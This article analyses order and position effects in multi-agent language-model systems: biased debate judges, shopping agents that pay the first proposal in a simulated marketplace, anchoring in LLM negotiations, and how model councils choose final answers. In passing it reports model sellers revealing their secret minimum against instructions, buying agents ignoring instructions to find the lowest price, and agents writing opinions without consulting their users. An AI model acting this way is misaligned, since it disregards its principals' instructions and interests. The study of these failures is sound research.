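### The side the judge reads first

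*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a bias against the side that was shown second in debates with simultaneous turns. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about technical subjects, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest in developing them. The judges saw every debate once with the correct side first and once with it second.

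Three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strongly favoured the side they read first. The table shows results for judges whose prompts contained a true general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. The last column is 100% minus the judge's accuracy when the correct side came second.

| Judge | Chose the first side when it was right | Chose the first side when it was wrong |
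|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 71.6% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.9% | 4.0% |

A perfect judge would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Gemma chose the first side slightly more often when that side was wrong, so the content of the arguments seems to have had almost no useful effect on its verdicts.

The belief in the prompt did not cause the bias. Without that belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Coming first raised a side's chance of winning by 41 points. Being right raised it by only 26 points, since Llama chose the first side 83.3% of the time when that side was right and 57.6% when it was wrong.

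Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, showed no significant order effect but was still an unreliable judge. When its prompt contained a false general belief, it was right 7.1% of the time with the correct side first and 9.1% with it second. A check for position bias would not have detected these errors.

Kenton and colleagues' judges often had position biases too, and these were stronger in debates than when the judges answered questions in other ways. In the transcripts, a debater called Alice always defended the first answer listed, and her speech always appeared before her opponent's. The bias could therefore come from the order of the answers, the order of the speeches or both. Kenton and colleagues also report that an influential earlier study by Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when it used only one order. With that design, a judge who preferred the first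 answer would look accurate.

People may have a similar bias. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates between models about who was guilty in a detective story. Each person read one debate without seeing the story. When the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, 63% of people chose correctly, compared with 41% when it spoke second. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias in human judgment. In the other debates, the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%, which means that people chose the first speaker 68% of the time even when that side was wrong.

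The second speaker had the last word in these debates, so an advantage in replying would have pushed the result the other way. But the debaters followed a fixed plan and couldn't introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, which limited what the last speaker could gain.

A more serious problem is that the study used only four stories and never changed the order within a story. In two of them, the side accusing the culprit always spoke first, and in the other two it always spoke second. The stories also differed in difficulty. Among participants who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% for the two stories in which the side accusing the culprit went first, and 51% and 29% for the other two. A first-speaker advantage could produce this gap, but so could the second pair of stories being harder. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would both fall in the first group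 by chance one time in six.

Liu and colleagues' design balances the number of stories but not their difficulty, so difficulty could still confound the effect of position, although they argue that the balance prevents confounding. The study had 369 participants, but order varied across only four stories.

Six language models also judged the four unmanipulated debates. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, which is slight evidence against the idea that the second pair was harder for everyone. It isn't conclusive, because there were so few verdicts and the models may have position biases of their own. Running each story in both orders with new participants could settle the question.

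### What simultaneous turns can fix

Simultaneous turns remove the advantage that Kovařík and Carey describe, because the second debater no longer gets an extra reply. But both closing speeches now go unanswered, so either debater can make a bold claim at the end. Simultaneous turns also don't reduce position bias, because the judge still has to read one side first. The small open-weight judges showed their large first-position bias in debates of this kind.

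Comparing simultaneous and sequential debates would show how much the extra reply helps. Suppose the side that the judge reads second wins 45% of simultaneous debates, and the second speaker wins 60% of sequential ones. The extra reply would then add about 15 points, not the 10 you would get by comparing 60% with an even split, because the judge's bias towards the first side already puts the second side below 50%. Carro and colleagues ran both formats with the same debaters and judge, so they may already have most of the data for this calculation.

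For panels of judges that discuss their verdict, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* balances positions in a way that takes less computation. Each judge reads the panel's first-round messages in one order and its second-round messages in reverse. In a panel of three, the average position of every judge's messages is therefore second. The study had no comparison group without the reversal, so we don't know whether it helped.

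### Averaging over both orders

Drawing lots for which side comes first is fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the judge any better. Imagine a judge that always picks the side it reads first. Over many debates, each debater wins half the time, but every verdict is worthless because it depends only on the draw.

Kenton and colleagues recommend random order. Using both orders for every question doubled the computation but didn't significantly change average accuracy. The judges' average preference for one position also stayed the same, as one would expect, since a judge who prefers the first side does so in both orders. Only the variance of that preference fell. Random order is enough for estimating a judge's average accuracy over thousands of questions, but not for someone who needs the answer to one question. It may also be enough for training, where rewards add up over many debates,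 although the noise would probably slow learning.

Without a belief in the prompt, Llama chose the correct statement 74.4% of the time before reading any debate. After it read the debates, its accuracy rose to 83.3% when the correct side came first and fell to 42.4% when it came second. The average over both orders, 62.8%, shows only the net decline. Since both orders used the same debates, at least 41% of them must have received different verdicts in the two orders.

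The two readings are more useful if the designer compares them debate by debate, for example by accepting a verdict only when both orders give the same one. Llama would then decide at most 59% of the debates, but at least 72% of those verdicts would be right. The other debates could go to a stronger judge or a person. Kenton and colleagues' version of the double run is less suited to this because they generated new debates for the second order, so the verdict could also change because the arguments did.

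If the judge gives probabilities, the designer can average them over both orders of each debate. Suppose the arguments justify giving one side a 60% chance of being right, but the judge adds 20 points to the side it reads first and takes 20 from the other. That side gets 80% in one order and 40% in the other. The average is 60%, so the bias cancels out and the verdict is still correct. This works only if the bias is about equally strong in both directions and the arguments affect the judge's estimate. Without a belief in its prompt, Gemma had an average accuracy of 47.5% over both orders. For a judge like that, averaging would remove the preference for the first side but leave accuracy close to chance.

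## The first offer in a simulated marketplace

Unlike a debate judge, who reads both sides before choosing, an AI agent that shops for someone can pay the first seller that replies and never see another offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a Microsoft Research simulation where language models act for both customers and businesses.

### Search, ask, propose, pay

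Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a catalogue, which returns names and short descriptions, and can then write to any number of businesses. A business's agent can reply with a message or a proposal that lists items and prices. The customer's agent buys by paying for a proposal, and the protocol doesn't require it to wait for a second one.

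The larger experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or home improvement contractors. Bansal and colleagues measured what each customer gained from a purchase as

U = V × F − P

P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. V is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, which the experimenters set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $15 on average, V is $30. A suitable restaurant that charges $13 then leaves the customer $17 better off, while one that charges the same but lacks the live music the customer asked for leaves them $13 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

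The formula has no penalty for time or messages. Agents also had instructions to find the lowest price that met every requirement, so by this measure an agent gains nothing by stopping early.

### First, second or third

The experimenters recorded whether agents paid for the first, second or third proposal they received. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the study, gives these shares:

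| Customer's agent | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

A sixth model, Qwen3-14B, bought nothing. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first offer. When it hired contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

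All of these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so each row is probably based on only 15 purchases. That is still enough to show a preference, because an agent choosing at random among three proposals would take the first at least 12 times in about one of every 3,500 sets of 15 purchases. GPT-4.1's nine out of 15 is weaker evidence, since chance would produce a result at least that high about 3% of the time.

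Bansal and colleagues describe the effect as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, based on the ratio of first proposals accepted to third proposals accepted. The ratio is 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.5 for GPT-4.1. It is undefined for GPT-4o, which never accepted a third proposal. With 15 purchases, the largest possible finite ratio is 14, so the top of the reported range must come from another calculation.

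The phrase "over quality" is harder to justify. The paper doesn't report how the experimenters timed the proposals, or whether the later ones were ever better. In a companion test of search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, taking the first one was a good decision. A direct test would make the second proposal cheaper by $1, $2 or $5 and find the discount at which the agent switches. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures marketing cues in this way, expressing a cue's effect on an AI shopper as the price premium it can offset.

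The companion test varied only where each business appeared in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose businesses in all three positions about equally often. Qwen3-4B favoured the last business on the list, choosing it 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, yet it always bought from the first business to make a proposal. The preference for first proposals is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary position bias. As Bansal and colleagues conclude, the agents probably paid as soon as they received an acceptable proposal.

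### How much the customers lost

Bansal and colleagues give no welfare figure for the first-proposal test, and the loss could be small even if agents strongly prefer the first proposal. Suppose all three proposals are suitable and their prices are drawn uniformly at random between $10 and $20. The first then costs $15 on average and the cheapest $12.50. With V at $30, an agent that always takes the first proposal earns its customer an average of $15 instead of $17.50, a loss of 14%. If some proposals lack a required amenity and the agent doesn't check, the loss is much larger.

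In the full marketplace, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare when the search gave them the three best-matching businesses. They did better than picking at random among all the suitable businesses, which is roughly how well an agent would do by taking the first suitable proposal regardless of price. They therefore seem to have compared prices to some extent, perhaps by asking about them in messages before any proposal arrived.

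Showing agents 100 businesses in their search results instead of 3 cut welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance contributed, since an agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor proposal first. But Claude Sonnet 4 also often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a fifth of its welfare even though it wrote to more than a hundred businesses. Repeating the 100-result condition with payments blocked until every business had replied would show how much of the loss came from early acceptance.

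It isn't known whether current models behave the same way. Every model in the test dates from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models or a later version of the platform. In a later talk about *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal repeated the original finding but put the share of first proposals at almost 80% to 100%, which leaves out GPT-4.1's 60%. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, draws conclusions from a model's choices only if the model passes a check for this effect. The audit in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favoured early options.

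### When it pays to stop

Taking the first offer can be sensible if getting another one is expensive. *BEACON* (2025) restates the standard rule, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. A buyer who receives offers one at a time and pays a fixed cost for each should stop once the expected saving from one more offer is no greater than that cost.

Take prices spread evenly between $10 and $20 again, and let z be the best price so far. The chance that the next offer is cheaper is (z − 10)/10, and if it is cheaper, it saves (z − 10)/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore (z − 10)²/20. Setting this equal to the cost of waiting gives the highest price the buyer should accept:

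| Cost of one more offer | Highest price to accept | Chance that the first offer qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $11 | 10% |
| $0.20 | $12 | 20% |
| $1.25 | $15 | 50% |
| $5.00 | $20 | 100% |

In a market like this, an agent that accepts every first offer is acting as if getting another offer cost at least $5, a third of the average price. Another message between two programs costs far less. The simulated agents also knew the average total price of the items they wanted, so they could at least have rejected offers above that average.

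Waiting has other drawbacks in real markets. A contractor may fill the free slot, another buyer may take the only bicycle, and a hungry customer wants dinner soon. More offers also give the agent more text to read, which may be one reason welfare fell with 100 search results.

A customer's search can also affect other customers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with *Magentic Marketplace*, models social learning from what customers find out before and after buying. In the model, making search easier without making it shallower improves this learning and leaves customers better off in the long run. Making each search more informative can have the opposite effect if only aggregate feedback is available.

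### Opening prices

Early acceptance determines which seller gets the sale. An opening offer can also anchor a single negotiation, pulling the final price towards it. This anchoring effect is separate from the first-proposer advantage in Rubinstein's model, which arises because delay makes an agreement less valuable.

The best-known evidence about people comes from three experiments that the psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler published in 2001. Whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price, and the first offer strongly predicted the final one. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its own target or on the opponent's alternatives or limit.

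*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) tests for the same effect in AgoraBench, its set of simulated markets. Three old Gemini models bought a camera from a seller that opened at $550 in one condition and $520 in another. In a third condition, the buyer named a price first. The table shows the average price paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
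|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

An earlier paper, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), reports the same nine averages, so the two papers provide evidence from only one experiment.

Raising the seller's opening price by $30 raised the final price by $5 to $15. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a habit of meeting in the middle. If both sides concede at the same rate, a seller that starts $30 higher finishes $15 higher, even if neither side's estimate of a fair price has changed.

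When the buyer opened instead of a seller asking $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid about $10 less and Gemini 1.0 Pro about $21 less, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid about $10 more. The average saving was $7. Oh and colleagues describe this as a potential first-mover advantage for the buyer, but the evidence for this is weak because only two of the three models paid less and the prices have no margins of error. The choice of model mattered more than who opened. Under the same rules, Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $37 to $63 more than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

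*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) gives cleaner evidence of anchoring. In its simulated market, several buyers and sellers post public offers. If a seller posts first, other sellers have to undercut that price to make a sale, so their offers stay close to it. Buyers who haven't posted yet don't have this constraint, but their opening offers also clustered around the first price. Some of this could be reasonable learning, since a trader who knows little about a market can learn from someone else's price. To separate learning from anchoring, an experimenter could tell the traders that the first price was random and see whether it still affects their offers.

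People and models can also respond differently to the same asking price. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared them in the sale of a house listed at $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more, but each knew only its own limit. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations, and their median prices were all lower:

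| Bargainers | Median price |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers and found that the model buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the seller's secret minimum. They call this extreme anchoring. However, several model sellers revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, and a buyer who knows the seller's minimum doesn't need an anchor to get a low price. The study also didn't vary who opened, so it can't show how much the first offer affected the final price. Prices weren't low in every version of the task, either. When the sides had different alternatives and time pressure, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the buyer's maximum, in four of six scenarios.

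### A better agent in the office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) kept the procedure the same and changed the model. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. A program called on the agents in random order, so replying faster gave them no advantage. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

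Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Compared with Haiku, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are sizeable differences in a market where the average price was about $20. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

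Opening prices may explain some of this. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found no clear effect of the instruction. It is unclear whether the higher asking prices raised the final prices or just reflected better items.

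Few people seem to have noticed which model they had. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were a small group of volunteers from the company that makes the models, and a difference of two or three dollars is easy to miss. But they saw the results of all four runs side by side. Someone whose agent always buys from the first seller to reply would have even less to compare their deal with, because better offers might never reach the agent.

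### Opening the offers together

A platform could prevent early acceptance by collecting proposals for a fixed time and then showing them all at once. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated search results evenly, which suggests that some models would then choose fairly. The order should still be random, because Qwen3-4B favoured the last place on a list and the shoppers in *A Cue's Hidden Price* favoured early options. As with a debate judge, random order removes the unfairness, but the agent still has a position bias.

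The waiting time can be short. If prices are spread evenly between $10 and $20, the cheapest of n offers costs 10 + 10/(n + 1) dollars on average, which is $15 with one offer, $12.50 with three, $12 with four and about $10.90 with ten. Waiting for the second and third offers saves $2.50, but waiting for the next seven saves only about $1.60 more. A platform that sells restaurant meals could stop accepting proposals after three or four suitable ones, and one that arranges building work could accept them for a day.

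A fixed window would also give businesses less reason to compete on speed, because a reply after two seconds would count the same as one after two minutes. Bansal and colleagues warn that if the first proposal nearly always wins, a business gains more from faster replies than from better food or lower prices. Keeping the proposals sealed until the window closes would also stop a late bidder from undercutting an earlier one by a cent.

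A prompt telling agents to wait for three proposals would be simpler, but some models may follow it less closely than others, as happened with instructions about time in the hiring negotiations. Blocking payment until the window closes works with any model. When requirements are as strict as in this marketplace, ordinary software can also do much of the comparison by discarding every proposal that lacks a required item and sorting the rest by price. The language model is still needed to find out details the proposals don't list, such as whether there is live music.

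Both sides could submit their first prices at the same time, as in *Used Car Salesbots?*, so that neither can respond to the other's number, but this does nothing about anchoring if they then haggle. Based on Galinsky and Mussweiler's result with people, a buying agent could also write down its target and limit before it reads the seller's price, and keep both in its prompt during the negotiation.

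## Who drafts the options and the final text in model councils

In a model council, every model writes its own answer before reading the others. This keeps the first model to answer from swaying the rest, just as showing all offers at once keeps the fastest seller in a marketplace from winning by default. Someone must then combine the answers into one, and whoever does so gains much of the influence that early speakers have in a debate.

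### Karpathy's council and its chair

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published LLM Council, a small program he wrote so he could read a book with several models. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of how it works. Several models answer a question separately, then review and rank the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. A "Chairman LLM" then reads the question, answers and rankings and writes the reply the user sees. The default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as chair, according to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing*.

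Having the models answer independently removes the first-speaker effect of round-robin debate, but position bias remains because the reviewers and the chair still read the answers in some order.

The chair also writes the final answer, and no later step checks it against the ranking. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues adapted Karpathy's code and told the chair to resolve disagreements by "favoring higher-ranked perspectives", but nothing enforces that instruction. If all four reviewers rank answer C first, the chair can still write up answer B. In *EdgeJury* (2026), a council of small models, the final answer to a multiple-choice question is the letter the chair picks.

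A chair that departs from the models' ranking may serve the user better. The models in Karpathy's council consistently praised GPT-5.1's answers about his book and ranked Claude's lowest, but he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's answers.

### Habermolt: a ballot instead of a chair

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and can join deliberations on a schedule. In a deliberation, the agent writes a short opinion for its user, reads the other opinions, and may add a candidate statement of the group's common ground. All the agents rank the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

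The Schulze method compares every pair of statements. Suppose nine agents rank three of them:

- Four agents rank A first, then B, then C.
- Three agents rank B first, then C, then A.
- Two agents rank C first, then A, then B.

Statement A beats statement B by 6 votes to 3, B beats statement C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, which is a majority cycle. The method resolves it by comparing chains of wins, each only as strong as its weakest win. A beats B with 6 votes and B beats C with 7, so A's chain to C has a strength of 6. C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, and therefore wins, because its direct win over B has a strength of 6 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5. With three statements, this is the same as ignoring the narrowest win in the cycle.

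The Schulze method has no voting order for a chair to exploit, so controlling the agenda means controlling which statements are on the list and when they arrive.

### A statement that arrives late

Agents can add statements at any time, but the Schulze method needs complete rankings. The site therefore inserts each new statement at the median rank on every existing ballot, and agents can move it when they next visit. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can decide the result when the list is short.

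Suppose someone adds statement D to the example above. The median rank among three statements is second, so D goes into second place and pushes the others down:

| Agents | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, D, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, D, A, B |

D now beats A by 5 to 4, B by 6 to 3 and C by 7 to 2, so it becomes the group's consensus statement before any of the nine agents has read it. If the site instead inserted D just below each agent's second choice, D would lose to A by 6 to 3, B by 7 to 2 and C by 5 to 4.

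A difference of one place in the ranking matters less on a longer list. If the number of old statements is even and every ballot ranks D exactly in the middle, D can't beat all of them. Half the old statements are above D on each ballot, so at least one must be above D on at least half the ballots.

The median rank helps a late statement when the existing ones divide the group, because each of those is near the bottom of many ballots, but hurts it when the group already has a favourite. If all nine agents put A first, D starts behind A on every ballot, and at least five agents have to update their rankings before D can win, even if all nine would prefer D after reading it. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation. This suggests that agents rarely update, although the count would be the same if new rankings replaced old ones.

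The site could avoid the guess by comparing D with each rival only on the ballots of agents that have read both.

### Ten ways to divide writing and choosing

An agent that both writes and ranks statements has a reason to write whichever statement will win, even if that statement represents its user less well. Low and colleagues therefore compared the site's method with nine others, using the opinions from ten deliberations. In some methods, one model read all the opinions and wrote the statement in a single call. In others, a model wrote 15 candidates for the agents to rank, or each agent wrote a candidate based on its own user's view.

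GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the results. To measure recognition, a judge read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether the method's statement or one from a plain single call represented that agent better. The plain call scores 50% by definition. The judges also rated how usable each statement would be for a policymaker, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table shows six of the ten methods.

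| Method | Recognition (GPT judge) | Recognition (Claude judge) | Usability (GPT judge) | Usability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting rule | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model writes, plain prompt | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model writes, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
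| Agents write from their own user's view, agents rank | 20% | 37% | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that recognition and usability trade off. A statement close to what everyone shares tends to be vague, and one that names an agency and a deadline loses some supporters. Compared with the site's own method, telling one model to be specific lowers recognition by 36 points when GPT-5.4-mini is the judge, but by only 6 when Claude Haiku 4.5 is. If Claude's judgments are accurate, a policymaker could have a much more usable statement with little loss of recognition.

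Changing the candidates affected recognition much more than changing the counting rule did. When a model wrote the candidates instead of the agents, under the same counting rule, recognition fell from 57% to 24% with one judge and from 88% to 36% with the other. This doesn't prove that agents should write them, because the site's statements had built up over weeks and the others came from a single round. Agents also wrote the candidates in the last row of the table, which scored about as badly. Those agents were prompted to start from their own user's view, whereas the site's normal prompt is to look for common ground. Whoever writes the agents' prompt also has some agenda control.

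Nobody asked the users whether they recognised the statements. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents the site hosted had ever revised one of their agent's opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase, so some of the agreement may come from the models rather than the people they represent.

### Three eye-care councils

Misaghi and colleagues tested Karpathy's design on 100 written eye cases. They set up three councils of four models each, one with expensive flagship models, one with faster and cheaper models, and one with open-source models. The member ranked highest on a public leaderboard chaired each council. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not on any council, graded every diagnosis and judged whether the advice could harm a patient.

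| Council | Correct: council | Correct: average member | Correct: best member | Harmful: council | Harmful: average member | Harmful: safest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 95% | 90.8% | 95% | 10% | 22.5% | 7% |
| Fast | 96% | 86.5% | 95% | 16% | 31.8% | 9% |
| Open-source | 91% | 83.2% | 92% | 22% | 38.5% | 28% |

The councils were clearly more accurate than their average member, but about as accurate as their best one. On their own, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 each gave harmful advice less often than their councils did, though the difference for the flagship council was only three cases. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker members may have diluted the strongest answers. A hospital that knows which model is best might gain little from adding the other three.

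The chair had unusual influence because it wrote one of the four answers, took part in the ranking and then wrote the final text. But each council kept the same chair throughout, so the experiment can't show what the chair contributed. The flagship council and GPT-5.2 Pro were both right or both wrong 99 times out of 100, and the fast council matched GPT-5.2 just as closely. The chair could have chosen those answers because of the rankings or because of its own preference.

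No published council study appears to have changed only the chair. This experiment would take little compute, because researchers could reuse the saved answers and rankings and rerun only the last step with each of the other three members as chair. With three councils and 100 cases each, that would take 900 calls. Researchers could also compare the chair's text with the top-ranked answer to see whether writing a new text adds anything to the ranking.

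The closest evidence comes from Abdelnabi and colleagues' negotiations, which succeeded much less often when a weaker model played the company that made the final offer. But that company also negotiated throughout the talks, so its role in writing the final offer may not explain the whole drop.

### A writer who sees only the notes

In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) split the chair's job into two steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions from memory. An analyst, Grok 4.6, read the three answers and wrote notes on their claims, conflicts and sources. In a second call, Grok 4.6 wrote the final answer from the question and the notes, without seeing the original answers.

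The analyst therefore controls the writer's options. For a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the analyst ruled out naming a best insurer without comparing policy wordings. The final answer gave no firm ranking, and the council scored 57.4, below all three of its members, which had scored between 57.5 and 65.8. The analyst's decision may have been sensible, but the scoring guide called for a ranking. Readers can at least find the decision in the analyst's notes, whereas an ordinary chair leaves no such record.

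The researchers compared this council with a single call in which Grok 4.6 read the three answers directly and wrote the result. The council scored 70.98 out of 100 and the single call 69.12, a difference of 1.87 points before rounding (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48). The council also kept more of the details that only one member had supplied. It met 51.1% of the scoring points that exactly one member had met, against 43.7% for the single call.

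The comparison is seriously flawed because the two methods may have used different versions of the model on some questions. The council's calls all came back labelled "grok-4.6-build", but 32 of the single calls came back labelled "grok-4.6". On the 68 questions where the labels matched, the single call was ahead by 1.69 points. The council must therefore have led by about 9.4 points on the other 32, where it won 29 times and lost three, so its whole advantage comes from the questions where the labels differed. The labels don't prove that the versions differed, and those 32 questions may differ in other ways, but the result is poor evidence for adding an analyst. The council also used about three times as much generated text to combine the answers.

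Claude Opus 5 scored 70.52 alone, so this council too only matched its best member. Grok 4.6 scored 50.19 without the others' work. A model can evidently be weak at answering questions and still combine other models' answers well. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports the same about Aya, which answered questions poorly but summarised accurately. The best member is therefore not necessarily the best chair, although the eye-care councils chose their chairs largely for how well they performed alone.

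The members' answers always appeared in the same order, with GPT first and Claude last. The analyst may have favoured an answer because of its position, and the design can't separate that effect from the answer's quality.

### A representative and five peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a representative agent reads answers and short arguments from five peers, in random order, and then decides alone. The experimenters told some peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The table gives the representative's accuracy on science and mathematics questions and questions where the right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information.

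| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, science and mathematics | GPT-4o, too little information (gender) | o4-mini, too little information (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 82.7% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% |

Accuracy fell much faster once the misleading peers had a majority, even for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Ko and colleagues treat this drop as a weakness of representatives, but a vote among the same peers would have done worse. With three of the five peers backing one wrong answer, a vote would always be wrong, while the representative was still right on 41% to 83% of the questions.

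A vote would have been safer against a single persuasive peer, because that peer would have had only one vote in five however much it wrote. When one misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, fell by about 10 points on questions whose answer was in the text. In another example, a small representative had four correct peers but still adopted the wrong answer of the fifth, a larger model.

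### A strong chair or a binding vote

The main argument for a strong chair is that it can choose a correct answer that most members missed. Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, had one model try each problem with four reasoning strategies, then used another call to combine the results. On a set of visual puzzles, one strategy with a lower average score solved 14% of tasks missed by all the others. A majority vote can't select an answer that only one of four strategies reached. For short-answer and multiple-choice questions, the combining call compares the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting the answers. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model specifically for this job.

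A chair that can overrule a wrong majority can also overrule a right one, so its rescue rate needs to be reported with the rate at which it overturns correct answers. Suppose a majority vote gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a minority has the right answer on ten of the other 20. If the chair rescues three of those ten but also overturns three of the 80 correct majorities, an error rate of less than 4%, the council still gets 80 right.

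The evidence for binding votes is stronger on questions of judgment. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, 2025), 20 models ranked one another's responses to conflicts between people. Their joint ranking matched human evaluations better than any single model's did, so a chair that overrides such a ranking will probably make the result worse.

How well voting works also depends on the form of the answer. Votes are easy to count when the answer is a letter or a number, but even then, *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* found that voting matched summarising models only on yes-or-no questions. The best summarisers did better on competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions with many options. Essays are rarely identical, so models can only vote on which one to keep.

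Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, tested how much freedom to allow in the step that produces the final answer. A team of different models answered 42 tasks, and the researchers compared the team's result with a single answer from Claude Opus. When judges picked the best of the team's answers, that answer won 81% of the comparisons. A majority vote won 50%, and a model that blended the answers into a new text won 18%. The win rates shrank by 53% to 67% when judges who had taken no part in the selection did the scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction did not change.

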